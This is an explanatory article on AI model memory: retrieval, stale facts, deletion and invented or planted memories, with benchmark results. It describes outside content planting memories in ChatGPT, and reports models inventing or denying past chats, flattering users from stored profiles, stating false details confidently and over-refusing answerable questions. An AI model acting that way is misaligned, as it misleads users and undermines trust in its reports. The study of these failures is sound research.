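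This kind of agreement is hard for a user to notice. If the invented user asks, "Was it unfair to repaint the hall without asking my partner?", a warm reply that mentions how carefully they chose W-140 will seem attentive. The user can't see that, without the profile, the same model would have suggested an apology.

### Why less neglect often means more overuse

A model only imperfectly distinguishes stored details that belong in a reply from those that don't. Many changes to the prompt don't change how well it does this, but only make it use more stored details of both kinds. Mistral 7B, the smallest model that Yoon and colleagues tested, applied the fewest unsuitable preferences, but only because it applied few preferences of any kind. Gemini 3 Pro applied the most suitable preferences and also the most unsuitable ones.

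The model has many more chances to overuse the past than to ignore it when it's needed, because so few messages need it. At RealCompanion's rate of 3.4%, 34 of every 1,000 messages need something from outside the current thread and 966 do not. Suppose the program searches before every reply and the "memories" heading raises use by 14 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. About five more replies would draw on the past where it might help, and about 97 more where it isn't needed. A needless mention of the hall usually does less harm than the wrong paint code, but so many needless mentions would be tiresome.

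Asking the model to check which memories are relevant before it answers reduces overuse but can lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested three versions of this check and two methods that condense the memories into a shorter text, using a score that rises as overuse falls. With GPT-4o mini, the stronger methods raised the score by up to 20% but lowered accuracy on LoCoMo by up to 8.5%. The milder ones raised the score by at most 6.7% and left accuracy about the same. No method brought the score back to its level without memory.

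*Back to Basics* trims irrelevant text before the model answers. This can avoid the trade-off if it keeps the remark that matters, because the model then has less irrelevant text to misuse and can find the evidence more easily.

Training could in principle improve a model's judgement about when to use its memory, but the training signal has to reward leaving details out as well as using them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that existing automatic judges preferred replies with personal details more often than users did. An assistant trained on those judges' preferences would learn to overuse its memory. The researchers therefore trained a new judge on the users' choices. For people whose choices were not in its training data, it picked the preferred answer in 72.8% of cases where the preference was clear, more often than the existing judges did. The researchers have not yet used it to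 train an assistant.

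## Changed facts and deleted conversations

Similarity search can't identify which of the two paint codes is current, because both passages are about the hall paint and neither vector encodes whether its statement is still true. In the worked vector example, the outdated March passage scored higher than the May one, 0.96 to 0.80. To choose the current code, W-140, the assistant has to use dates or a record that the old code no longer applies.

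*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search returns an outdated version of a real fact that has changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The program stored every version as a sentence, and each question asked for the current version without stating it. Across 468 facts, embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and keyword search did so 59% of the time.

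### Keep both versions or overwrite the old one

A program can keep both versions and let the model choose, or it can replace the old one when the new one arrives. Murshed compared these approaches using two models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, whose scores appear in that order:

| What the program does | Current version ranked first | Correct answers, no dates shown | Correct answers, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
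| Keeps everything and ranks by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% / 61.1% | 95.9% / 95.7% |
| Keeps everything and puts the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% / 67.7% | 95.7% / 94.4% |
| Overwrites a stored sentence if the new one is similar enough | 85.9% | 87.4% / 87.2% | 92.9% / 91.5% |
| Always overwrites the right sentence (an ideal case) | 97.9% | 98.5% / 98.1% | 98.5% / 97.4% |

Showing the year next to each sentence nearly solved the problem, even when the search ranked the old version first. Without dates, better ranking made Qwen's answers worse. When Murshed reversed the order of the same sentences, Qwen's accuracy rose well above its accuracy with plain search, so the model was probably using whichever version came last.

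In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one of the unrelated statements for the outdated fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B.

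Many of the "current" facts in that test contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which made models more likely to answer with the old version. Nothing in a model's training favours W-104 over W-140, so Murshed's results are probably a better guide to the paint question. Apart from GLM-4.6, the models in both studies were fairly small.

Overwriting works only if the program can tell that two statements are about the same fact. Murshed made this harder by using short names in later statements, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Overwriting by similarity then ranked the current version first only 51.3% of the time, down from 85.9%. In the remark about W-140, the user wrote "the other one", which is vaguer than any short name in the test. A program comparing that message with the March choice might not connect them.

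Another approach is to keep both records and mark when each was valid. W-104 would be valid from March until the couple switched, some time before the sofa chat on 14 May, and W-140 from then on. The chat's date is when the assistant learned of the switch, not when it happened. The assistant could then also say which colour the couple had planned in March.

Marking outdated facts as no longer valid helps only if the search uses the marks. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system that does this. Graphiti marked the outdated fact in 157 of 179 changes, but its default search did not use the marks, and a model using the search results answered 59.3% of questions correctly. Putting the valid facts first raised that to 89.3%.

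### What a wrong update destroys

Suppose the user mentions in July that their sister painted her hall in W-152, and the program mistakes this for news about the user's own hall. If it overwrites the old record, no later search of the stored facts can find the correct code, W-140. If it adds a second record instead, the store contains a mistake but still has the correct code.

Murshed observed such losses in a reconstruction of a published method called ERASE. Each time a new fact arrives, a model reviews the five most similar stored facts and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, 98.0% of the final answers were right. With Qwen2.5 14B, the search results for 13.3% of the questions contained no version of the fact, because the model had deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention.

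Mem0's memory system, which has the same name as the company, used to let a model add, update or delete facts. The company says that updates sometimes erased key information and deletions removed facts that mattered later. The new design only adds facts, so when a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay in the store. This is the company's account of its own product, but it fits Murshed's results.

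Repeated rewriting can also damage a memory gradually. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 started with 19 puzzles that it could solve without any memory. It wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles with the lessons in its prompt. Lessons written from all the solutions at once did no harm. These were general lessons rather than facts about a user, so the result is only indirect evidence about profiles.

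*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used 78 LongMemEval questions on changed facts about users. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when given the relevant conversations, but 77% when it could keep only 300 characters of notes, which it rewrote after each conversation. Asked where someone called Rachel had moved, it replied that it had no information about her. Real profiles are much longer than 300 characters, but they also have to cover far more conversations.

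A program that adds facts without ever retiring any still has to determine which ones are current. Trusting the latest mention fails when someone repeats an old fact. In August the user might paste in an old shopping list that includes W-104. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, tested this case with 130 facts from software projects. With a memory system that tracked the current value of each fact, 98.5% of answers were correct. After the old statements appeared a second time, accuracy fell to 10.8%, because the system treated each repetition as a change back to the old value.

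A rule against restoring a retired value raised accuracy to 97.7%, but the same rule would fail when a user really does return to an old choice. If the couple went back to W-104, the program would get the same three codes in the same order as with the shopping list. No rule that uses only the values and their order can get both cases right. The program needs evidence of why the code appeared again, such as "we've gone back to W-104", or it can ask the user.

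Yadav also found that including the history lowered the model's accuracy, from 95.4% when the prompt contained only the current value to 84.6% when it gave the value as "was A; is now B". The model was small, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such errors. The paint question still needs the history, because the best answer mentions both codes.

The safest design is probably to keep the dated transcript and a separate record of which facts are current. If that record contains a mistake, the program can fix it by rebuilding the record from the transcript.

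### Favouring recent passages

A program can also lower a passage's score as it ages. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO*, describe two common versions:

$$F_{\text{mul}} = s \cdot 2^{-\Delta/h} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{add}} = \alpha\, s + (1-\alpha)\, 2^{-\Delta/h}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the question and the passage, $\Delta$ (delta) is the passage's age in days, and $h$ is the half-life, the number of days the freshness term $2^{-\Delta/h}$ takes to halve. In the second formula, $\alpha$ (alpha) is a weight between 0 and 1 given to similarity.

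Suppose the user asks about the paint on 14 November. The choice of W-104, made on 15 March, is 244 days old, and the sofa chat is 184 days old. The invented chat about hallway lights, which had a similarity of 0.64, took place ten days ago. The multiplying formula gives these scores:

| Half-life | March: W-104 | May: W-140 | Hallway lights | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.508 | Lights, May, March |
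| 180 days | 0.375 | 0.394 | 0.616 | Lights, May, March |
| 365 days | 0.604 | 0.564 | 0.628 | Lights, March, May |
| 730 days | 0.761 | 0.672 | 0.634 | March, May, lights |

The May passage beats the March one if

$$0.80 \cdot 2^{-184/h} > 0.96 \cdot 2^{-244/h}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 2^{60/h} > 1.2,$$

which holds for any half-life under about 228 days. But May beats the chat about lights only with a half-life above about 540 days, so no half-life puts it first among the three.

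The sofa chat would still reach the model if only the chat about the lights outranked it, because the model receives ten passages. But with a half-life of 30 days, any ten-day-old passage with a similarity above 0.015 outranks the sofa chat, and that could include nearly everything the user discussed that week. With a half-life of 180 days, the similarity has to be above 0.41, but many passages about other things still exceed that.

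Recency weighting works worst for old facts that are still true. If the user gave the hall's measurements two years ago, a half-life of 180 days reduces the score of even a perfect match to 0.06. This is a serious drawback when the message someone needs can be thousands of messages back, as it often was in the companion-app chats.

The adding formula penalizes age less, and in this case too little to rank May above March at the usual setting. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses a default $\alpha$ of 0.7. With that value, March leads by 0.112 on similarity, and May can gain at most 0.031 from being 60 days newer, at a half-life of about 147 days. No half-life puts May ahead unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.39.

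Systems often use half-lives much shorter than the paint example would need. Wei and colleagues report 30 days for OpenClaw, an AI agent program, and *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* uses 14 days by default. Those settings suit news or an agent's current task. Mem0 instead ranks recently used memories higher and unused ones lower, without deleting any. A paint code that nobody has asked about since May would also rank lower.

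One half-life can't suit every kind of fact, because a delivery date expires in a week and a wall colour may last ten years. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives facts different shelf lives. In its medical example, a patient's old and new treatments are equally similar to the question (0.8), so only their freshness distinguishes them. The current treatment has a shelf life of 98 days, while a genetic test result should hardly fade at all.

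Recall usually works better when the system first finds passages about the same fact, then uses dates only to choose among them. In Murshed's tests, putting the newer of the top two results first was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a score that mixed similarity and age. Sorting a larger pool only by date can be worse still. When Yadav tried it, recent statements about other things crowded out the relevant ones, and the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions. Even the better method works only if the sofa chat is among the first results.

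### Changes that nobody states

This user said "we switched", but people often mention an event without saying what it changed. In those cases the program has no statement of the new fact to store or date.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can keep track of users' changing preferences, using 360 simulated users with six months of conversations each. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never states the new preference. The model has to choose which of five replies suits the user today. When a preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies suits the old preference.

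If wrong choices were spread evenly, 25% would fall on that reply. All 25 models in the main test exceeded that share, choosing it in 29.2% of their wrong answers on average and 37.8% at most. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly.

The bias towards old preferences is consistent but small. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most errors had some other cause. Overall scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.

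In a smaller experiment with newer models, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 questions about changed preferences. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, so both models were better at using a stated change than at inferring one.

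Search didn't help, because a message about becoming a chief executive doesn't resemble a question about how to phrase advice. Keyword search found the conversation containing the life event for 18.5% of the questions, fewer than the 22.1% expected from picking passages at random.

In such cases, asking the user is usually better than guessing. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large changes in several related preferences, so an assistant that assumed new preferences after every event would often be wrong.

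*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and later mentions a broken leg, which clearly means they can't cycle to work for now. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall, the best of the existing models and memory systems tested. It did well when asked directly whether an old fact still held, answering 92% correctly when the old and new remarks concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives. It scored 30% when the question took the old fact for granted.

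A user could easily ask, "How many tins of W-104 do I need to touch up the hall?" The wording matches the outdated passage, so the search probably ranks that passage first, and the assistant may calculate the quantity correctly but for the wrong paint.

Chao and colleagues traced where one memory system, LightMem, went wrong. For questions like that one, its top 20 results included the new evidence 77.5% of the time, yet 99.0% of the answers in those cases were wrong. The problem started earlier, when the new evidence arrived. When LightMem found the old entry that the evidence affected, it classified that entry as needing an update in only 3.3% of cases.

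The researchers' own system, CUPMem, checks each new remark against older entries and marks those that no longer hold. Using the same model, GPT-4o mini, CUPMem scored 78% and 75% on the two sets of questions that assumed an old fact, while LightMem scored 1% or less. CUPMem did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro when the model had to apply the change without any hint in the question. OpenAI's product has the same difficulty, and still failed about a quarter of the prompts in OpenAI's own test of staying current.

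### What happens when the user deletes the sofa chat

If the user deletes the sofa chat in December, the transcript disappears from the chat history, but the remark about W-140 may already exist in several other places.

The search index contains the passage's words or its embedding, which a well-built program removes along with the transcript. A graph index may at first only mark the entry as deleted and remove it at the next rebuild, because links between other passages run through it. The help pages on memory from OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe this step.

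A profile or saved memory may contain a copy too, and here the rules differ:

- **Claude, current memory.** Anthropic says that memory entries made from a chat stay when the user deletes the chat or when it expires. The user has to delete each entry separately.
- **Claude, older Enterprise memory.** Deleting a chat also deletes its summary, and the overview of all chats drops the information within 24 hours.
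- **ChatGPT, saved memories.** A saved memory survives the deletion of the chat it came from. If the user deletes the memory too, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.
- **ChatGPT, information derived from past chats.** If the user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules this information for deletion within 30 days. The chats themselves and any saved memories stay. For a user who deletes a single chat and leaves the setting on, OpenAI gives no deadline and says only that updates can take time.

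The fact may also appear in other conversations. When the assistant answered the paint question in November, its reply put "W-140" into a new transcript, and deleting the sofa chat doesn't remove it from there.

Deletion can bring back an outdated fact. If the deleted sofa chat was the only record of the switch, the March passage is the best evidence left, and the assistant will answer "W-104". Claude's older design would probably do the same after its next update, because its overview depends on the remaining chats. The current design might still answer "W-140" from a saved topic, which is convenient for a user who was only tidying up but not for one who wanted the information gone.

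### Removing a fact completely

*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey, notes that forgetting can mean removing a memory, hiding it, archiving it or lowering its rank. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is one of the weaker kinds. It makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up but doesn't delete the chat, file or email it came from. This may be enough for someone who is tired of hearing about a topic, but it doesn't remove a password that someone pasted into a chat.

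To remove a fact fully, the user has to clear every place that contains it:

1. Search the chat history for the fact and delete every chat that mentions it, including archived chats and later ones in which the assistant repeated it.
2. Delete the saved memory or topic. In ChatGPT, also remove the fact from the memory summary. In Claude, also check the separate memory of any project where it came up.
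3. In ChatGPT, delete any Library file that contains the fact, and disconnect any app that does, such as Gmail. Disconnecting an app doesn't change past chats that already used its content.
4. Allow time for the deletions to take effect, then check the memory page again.

If a user deletes only the memory, the assistant can still search the remaining chats or learn from them again. OpenAI warns that if a user turns Memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history. The same applies to "Delete and turn off memory", which clears what the summary shows but keeps the chats. Claude's "Reset memory" permanently deletes all memories, including those of projects, but chat search has its own switch and can still find the old conversations.

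Asking the assistant whether it still knows the fact is a poor test. It may say no because it didn't search, and in an ordinary chat the question creates a new record of the fact. A ChatGPT user can avoid the new record by asking in a temporary chat with personalisation on. In Claude, it is better to check the list of topics in the settings and search the chat history.

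## Invented, denied and planted memories

An assistant can also get past conversations wrong when no facts have changed and the user hasn't deleted anything. It may describe a conversation that never happened, deny one that did, or claim the user said something they didn't.

### Conversations that never happened

Suppose the user asks, "Which sealant did we choose for the hall floor?" when they never discussed one. The search still returns the ten closest passages, perhaps including one about the hall paint they chose in March and another about resealing the bath. The model can easily turn these into a reply such as "We settled on a clear matt sealant to go with W-104." The wording of the question makes this more likely because it implies that they chose one.

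Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print the text it receives about a user, but the output contained errors. According to Embrace The Red, the printed list of saved memories sometimes included details from other parts of that text. The model also made up the "memory-wipe events" in one overview, which Rehberger thinks it inferred from recent chats about memory.

A model may also accept a false premise when it has no stored text. In one conversation from *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), the user said their laptop had died during an earlier chat about physics. The model could not see that chat, but it asked whether the user wanted to continue it. When another user asked directly whether it remembered their last conversation, the model indicated that it could not.

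A memory system ought to help here, because the program can check what the user really said. Hu and colleagues found the opposite. In 200 of their questions, they asked about plausible but false versions of things in a user's past. A score of 100 means that the model fully resisted the false memory:

| Model | No memory | Plain search | Three memory systems (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2–23.4 |
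| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 15.9 | 14.0–17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.8 | 26.8 | 16.7–20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 25.8 | 18.5–22.5 |

A likely reason is that a false version of an event resembles the real one, so the search returns the real one and the model treats the related passage as confirmation. A model without memory can more easily avoid confirming a false event, since it can say that it has no record of earlier chats, yet three of the four models scored below 40 even without memory. All four are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may resist better.

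### Errors already in the store

Sometimes the model accurately relays a note that was already wrong when the program wrote it. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors by separately checking what memory systems stored, how they updated it and how GPT-4o answered from it. The tests used 20 simulated users with about 1,500 turns of conversation each.

The conversations contain traps in which the assistant mentions a false detail and the user doesn't confirm it. In one, the assistant says the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the memory system still stores Mark.

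| System | Real facts stored | Unconfirmed assistant remarks stored | Questions answered wrongly | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 34.7% |

Mem0 stored the assistant's unconfirmed remarks about as often as it stored real facts. Memobase stored fewer of them but missed about 85% of the real facts. MemOS gave the best answers, though several of the researchers who ran the comparison had helped develop it. When the researchers padded the chat histories with irrelevant conversation to about a million tokens per user, MemOS stored 71% of the unconfirmed remarks.

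An assistant might suggest two paint colours, W-104 and W-118, and the user might choose W-104. If the program stores both as colours the user likes, the assistant may later present W-118 as the user's own idea.

In *MemGuard*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced each error on LoCoMo to the step where it began. Some questions had no answer in the conversations, so the model should have abstained. When it answered anyway, 97.7% of the errors began with something the program had written into memory. When the conversations did contain the answer, 63.8% of the errors began in the search, which had missed the evidence or ranked it too low.

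The 97.7% figure probably overstates the role of note-writing, because the method attributes each error to the earliest fault it finds. If a stored note is misleading and the model also fails to notice that the note doesn't answer the question, only the note is counted as the cause. In tests by Hu and colleagues, plain search, which does little or no rewriting, also made models much worse at rejecting false memories. Cleaner notes would therefore prevent some invented memories but not all.

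In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) chose every fact about some simulated users before generating their conversations, so that each stored fact could be checked. The model got 24.2% of questions wrong when the memory program had distorted or dropped the relevant fact, and 1.6% wrong when the stored version was correct. The same AI model checked the stored facts and graded the answers, so its mistakes could have inflated this difference. Some of the difference could also come from facts that are hard both to store and to answer questions about.

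A note can also sound more certain than the remark it came from. The user might say, "The bedroom could be W-118, I'd have to check," and the program might store "The bedroom paint is W-118." Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that AI agents discounted a hedged note but followed one stated as fact as if someone had verified it, whatever source the note named. Labelling notes "unverified" made no difference, and telling the agent not to trust them made it hold back on correct ones too. Keeping the tentative wording when storing the remark worked better.

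### What ChatGPT saved about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a real product. It analyses data that 80 regular ChatGPT users requested under European privacy law and donated for research. Of these users, 65 had saved memories in their data, 2,050 in total. These memories are separate notes, an older design that ChatGPT has been replacing with a summary since June 2026.

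ChatGPT had written 96% of the notes without a request. The researchers used a rough method to identify requests, searching the user's message for words such as "remember" and "save", but a larger study had a similar result. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of a request in only 0.6%. An AI model labelled the memories, and Garimella calls the work a first pass.

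Dash and colleagues found that 52% of the notes contained at least one statement about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or preference. Such statements are easy to get wrong because they often depend on interpretation. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. Another user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a character in a story, a more interesting occupation. ChatGPT saved the new occupation as creative director at a sustainable fashion brand, which seems to have been its own suggestion.

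To measure how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each note with the user's history:

| How the note relates to what the user wrote | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The last two rows add up to 9%, or about three notes for a typical user with around 30. The true figure could be lower, because GPT-4o didn't have access to the files users had uploaded, and some notes came from those. It could also be higher, because the history included earlier notes, so a wrong note could count as support for a later one.

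The study's headline figure, that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, is less informative because it measures how many of a note's words also appear in the user's history. The note "User likes Nirvana" could score well even if the user dislikes the band.

### Planted memories

Misattribution becomes a security problem when the words come from someone who wants to influence the assistant. If the assistant reads a web page or file for the user, text from it can end up in memory as if the user had said it, and then affect later chats about other things. Embrace The Red warned in May 2025 that outside content could still make ChatGPT save a memory without the user's consent. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had left ChatGPT's own replies out of the list of recent chats partly to reduce this risk. OpenAI's user controls mostly help afterwards, by letting users delete what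 ChatGPT has saved. Keeping a record of who said what also seems to help. Spencer planted false claims in simulated users' emails and asked 14 questions about them. The model never repeated a claim as fact when it had the full transcript, or when the memory system stored each claim with its source. Two systems that stored statements without sources each failed two questions. With so few questions, even a system that passed them all could fail up to 19% of the time.

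### "We never discussed that"

An assistant may falsely deny a past conversation because the search missed the passage or the model didn't search. The user may also have switched the feature off, or had the original conversation in another project or an incognito chat. Anthropic says Claude also does not search chats in which it used the user's linked financial accounts. If the user had checked their bank balance with Claude while choosing W-140, the search would not find that chat. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT "doesn't remember every detail from past chats" and recommends saved memories for anything it should always keep in mind.

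An empty search is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that when users refer to an earlier conversation, they are right 90% of the time, and that the search finds 80% of the conversations that exist. If it finds nothing, the probability that the conversation took place is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.64.$$

The top line is the chance that the conversation exists and the search missed it. The bottom line adds the chance that it never existed, in which case the search always comes back empty. With these invented but plausible figures, an assistant that said "we never discussed that" after every empty search would be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. "I searched and found nothing" would always be true, provided the model did search. A second empty search would lower the probability that the conversation exists to 26% if the two searches were independent,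 but searches with similar wording tend to miss the same passages.

The model's explanation of why it found nothing is also unreliable. It can't inspect the index or the user's settings unless the program describes them in the context window, and its training data may describe an older version of the product or a different product. It can therefore generate "I can't access past chats" as a likely reply whether or not that is true of the program it runs in.

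Rehberger compared the printouts from two accounts but still warned that some findings might be inaccurate because of invented details. Comparing accounts exposes one-off inventions but not a mistake that the model makes every time. A search shown on screen, a link to an old chat and the settings page are better evidence because they come from the program rather than the model.

### Guessing too often or refusing too often

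An assistant that refuses whenever the evidence looks weak would invent very little, but it would also refuse many questions it could have answered. In *MOSAIC*, Tsang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors with simulated histories of text, images, video and audio. They wrote 784 answerable questions and 139 for which they had removed the evidence. None of the twelve systems did well on both kinds. The system with the highest score on the answerable questions, 73.2%, correctly declined only 41.0% of the unanswerable ones. MemoryOS correctly declined more than 88% of the unanswerable questions but also refused over 61% of the answerable ones.

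Which error matters more depends on what people ask. Suppose the history contains answers to 95 of every 100 questions about the past. The first system would get some of those 95 wrong and invent answers to about three of the other five. MemoryOS would invent less, but it would refuse to answer about 58 of the 95, and most people would find it useless at that rate.

The cost of a wrong answer matters too. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right, $b$ the benefit of a right answer and $c$ the cost of a wrong one, both compared with no answer. Answering is worthwhile when

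$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a right answer saves the user £2 worth of time searching old chats and a wrong one wastes £40 on a tin of paint, the model should name a paint code only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. A much less certain guess is fine when the user asks which film they enjoyed last month.

Models are not good at judging this. In Spencer's tests on longer histories, the most accurate memory system said it didn't know in only 8 of 972 answers, so users got almost no warning of its errors. When it was wrong, it confidently gave a false detail 93.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a simpler system that searched by embedding. The more accurate system still gave false details on fewer of all questions, 12.8% compared with 17.0%.

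Supplying more text makes models less willing to abstain. Ha and colleagues found that as they increased the number of passages, the model answered more questions correctly but declined fewer of the unanswerable ones. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) saw a similar effect in 1,500 questions about facts that were missing from a patient's conversations with doctors. The table gives the share of questions on which each model correctly abstained:

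| Model | No conversations | Latest visit only | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 35.5% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.5% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 0% | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 20.4% | 92.6% | 74.7% |

Claude Haiku answered every question about a patient even when it had no conversations to read and no other information about the patient. All four models did best when given only the latest visit, but a chat assistant can't drop all older conversations, because they may contain the answer.

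Telling a model that it may say "unknown" can make it decline questions whose answers are in the prompt. In an early version of their experiment on outdated facts, Poikarayil and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged this response, and the model declined 46 of 74 questions even when the prompt contained only the current fact. Those facts contradicted common knowledge, though, and the model answered 25 of 26 questions correctly when there was no such contradiction. Paint codes don't contradict common knowledge, so this kind of instruction should do less harm in a personal history.

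The assistant can often avoid both guessing and refusing by saying what it found. If the search misses the sofa chat, a good reply to the November question would be: "In a chat from 15 March you chose W-104. I didn't find anything later about the hall paint." The reply is true, and it gives the user a chance to remember the switch before buying the wrong paint.

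## Testing the system and finding the step that failed

To measure how often an assistant recalls things like W-140, a developer needs questions with known answers and a record of which passages contain those answers. The developer can then score the search and the reply separately.

### Three measures on three questions

Suppose a test has only three questions, and the program gives the model the top five passages for each:

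| Question | Rank of each evidence passage | Recall@5 | Reciprocal rank | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What paint is on the hall walls now? | 1 (March), 8 (May) | 0.5 | 1 | "W-104" (wrong) |
| When does the sofa arrive? | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | Right date |
| Which primer did we buy? | 20 | 0 | 0.05 | "I couldn't find that" (wrong) |

Recall@5 averages (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, considers only the first evidence passage in each ranking. A question scores 1 if that passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on:

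$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{3}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{20}\right)\approx 0.43$$

Answer accuracy is the share of replies that are right, here one in three.

The paint question gets a perfect reciprocal rank because the March passage comes first, yet the user would buy the wrong paint. For facts that have changed, a more useful measure is the share of questions for which the search found all the evidence. *MGMem* (2026) reports this share, the share for which the search found any evidence, and the accuracy on only those questions with complete evidence.

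Recall figures are comparable only at the same k, the number of top results counted. In *Back to Basics*, one plain embedding search found 50.0% of LoCoMo's evidence sessions in its top three results, 58.3% in its top five and 71.8% in its top ten. High recall doesn't guarantee correct answers. Hebb Mind's developers report that their memory system has a recall@10 of 95.75% on LoCoMo but an answer accuracy of 77.9%.

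### The main public tests

For LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues started from 164 attributes of a person, such as belongings and life events. Llama 3 70B drafted questions about them, and human experts filtered the questions and rewrote all those they kept. Models then simulated chats in which the user reveals the needed fact indirectly, for example by asking for help with car insurance instead of announcing a new car. People edited these chats, and the researchers inserted them among unrelated ones. The 500 questions cover single facts, preferences, dates, changed facts and facts spread over several chats, and 30 of them are based on something the user never said. GPT-4o grades the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

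LoCoMo's conversations are between two people, not a user and an assistant. Language models wrote the conversations, and people edited them. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) counts 1,986 questions. Of these, 446 test whether a system declines to answer, but *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that 444 of those 446 have an empty answer key. Most developers therefore report results on the other 1,540.

LoCoMo's original scoring counted the words that an answer shared with the correct one. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) argues that this penalizes good answers that are worded differently. In one of its examples, the correct answer is that Melanie got hurt and had to take a break from pottery, and the system replied that she had been in a serious car accident. The paper counts this reply as correct, but it mentions neither an injury nor pottery, so the low word score was arguably fair. Most developers now have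 a model compare each answer with the correct one and label it CORRECT or WRONG.

BEAM is the longest of the three. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) objected in *Beyond a Million Tokens* that most earlier tests join short chats from different users, which makes the topics easy to separate. For BEAM, language models planned a continuous storyline for each invented user, then wrote the messages from that plan. The 100 conversations range from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Each has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities, such as following an old instruction or noticing that the user has contradicted themselves.

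Human annotators listed the points a good answer to each BEAM question should contain. A model scores each point 0, 0.5 or 1, and the question's score is the average. Questions about the order of events use a rank correlation instead. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) at first scored these questions like the rest, which raised its total by about four points.

### ChatGPT in August 2024, and the best scores now

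Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, in August 2024. For each of 97 questions, people typed three to six chats into the product and then asked the question in a new one. GPT-4o got 91.8% right when it could read all the chats. ChatGPT got 57.7% right from memory with GPT-4o and 71.1% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Coze got 33.0% with GPT-4o.

ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chats went on, while Coze often failed to save facts that the user revealed indirectly. The ChatGPT tests covered its original saved notes, before it could draw on past chats.

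Memory systems now score far higher on all three tests. *Agent Zero Memory* reports 95.6% on LongMemEval-S, and *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% with a 27-billion-weight model running locally. Zep, a company that sells a memory system, claims 94.7% on LoCoMo. Mem0 reports 64.1 on BEAM at a million tokens. At 10 million, *Mnemon* (Wang, 2026) reports that the best of 11 systems scored 59.8 in a re-evaluation called OmniMemEval.

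| Test | Early score | High score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | 64.0% (GPT-4o with the full history, 2024) | 95.6% |
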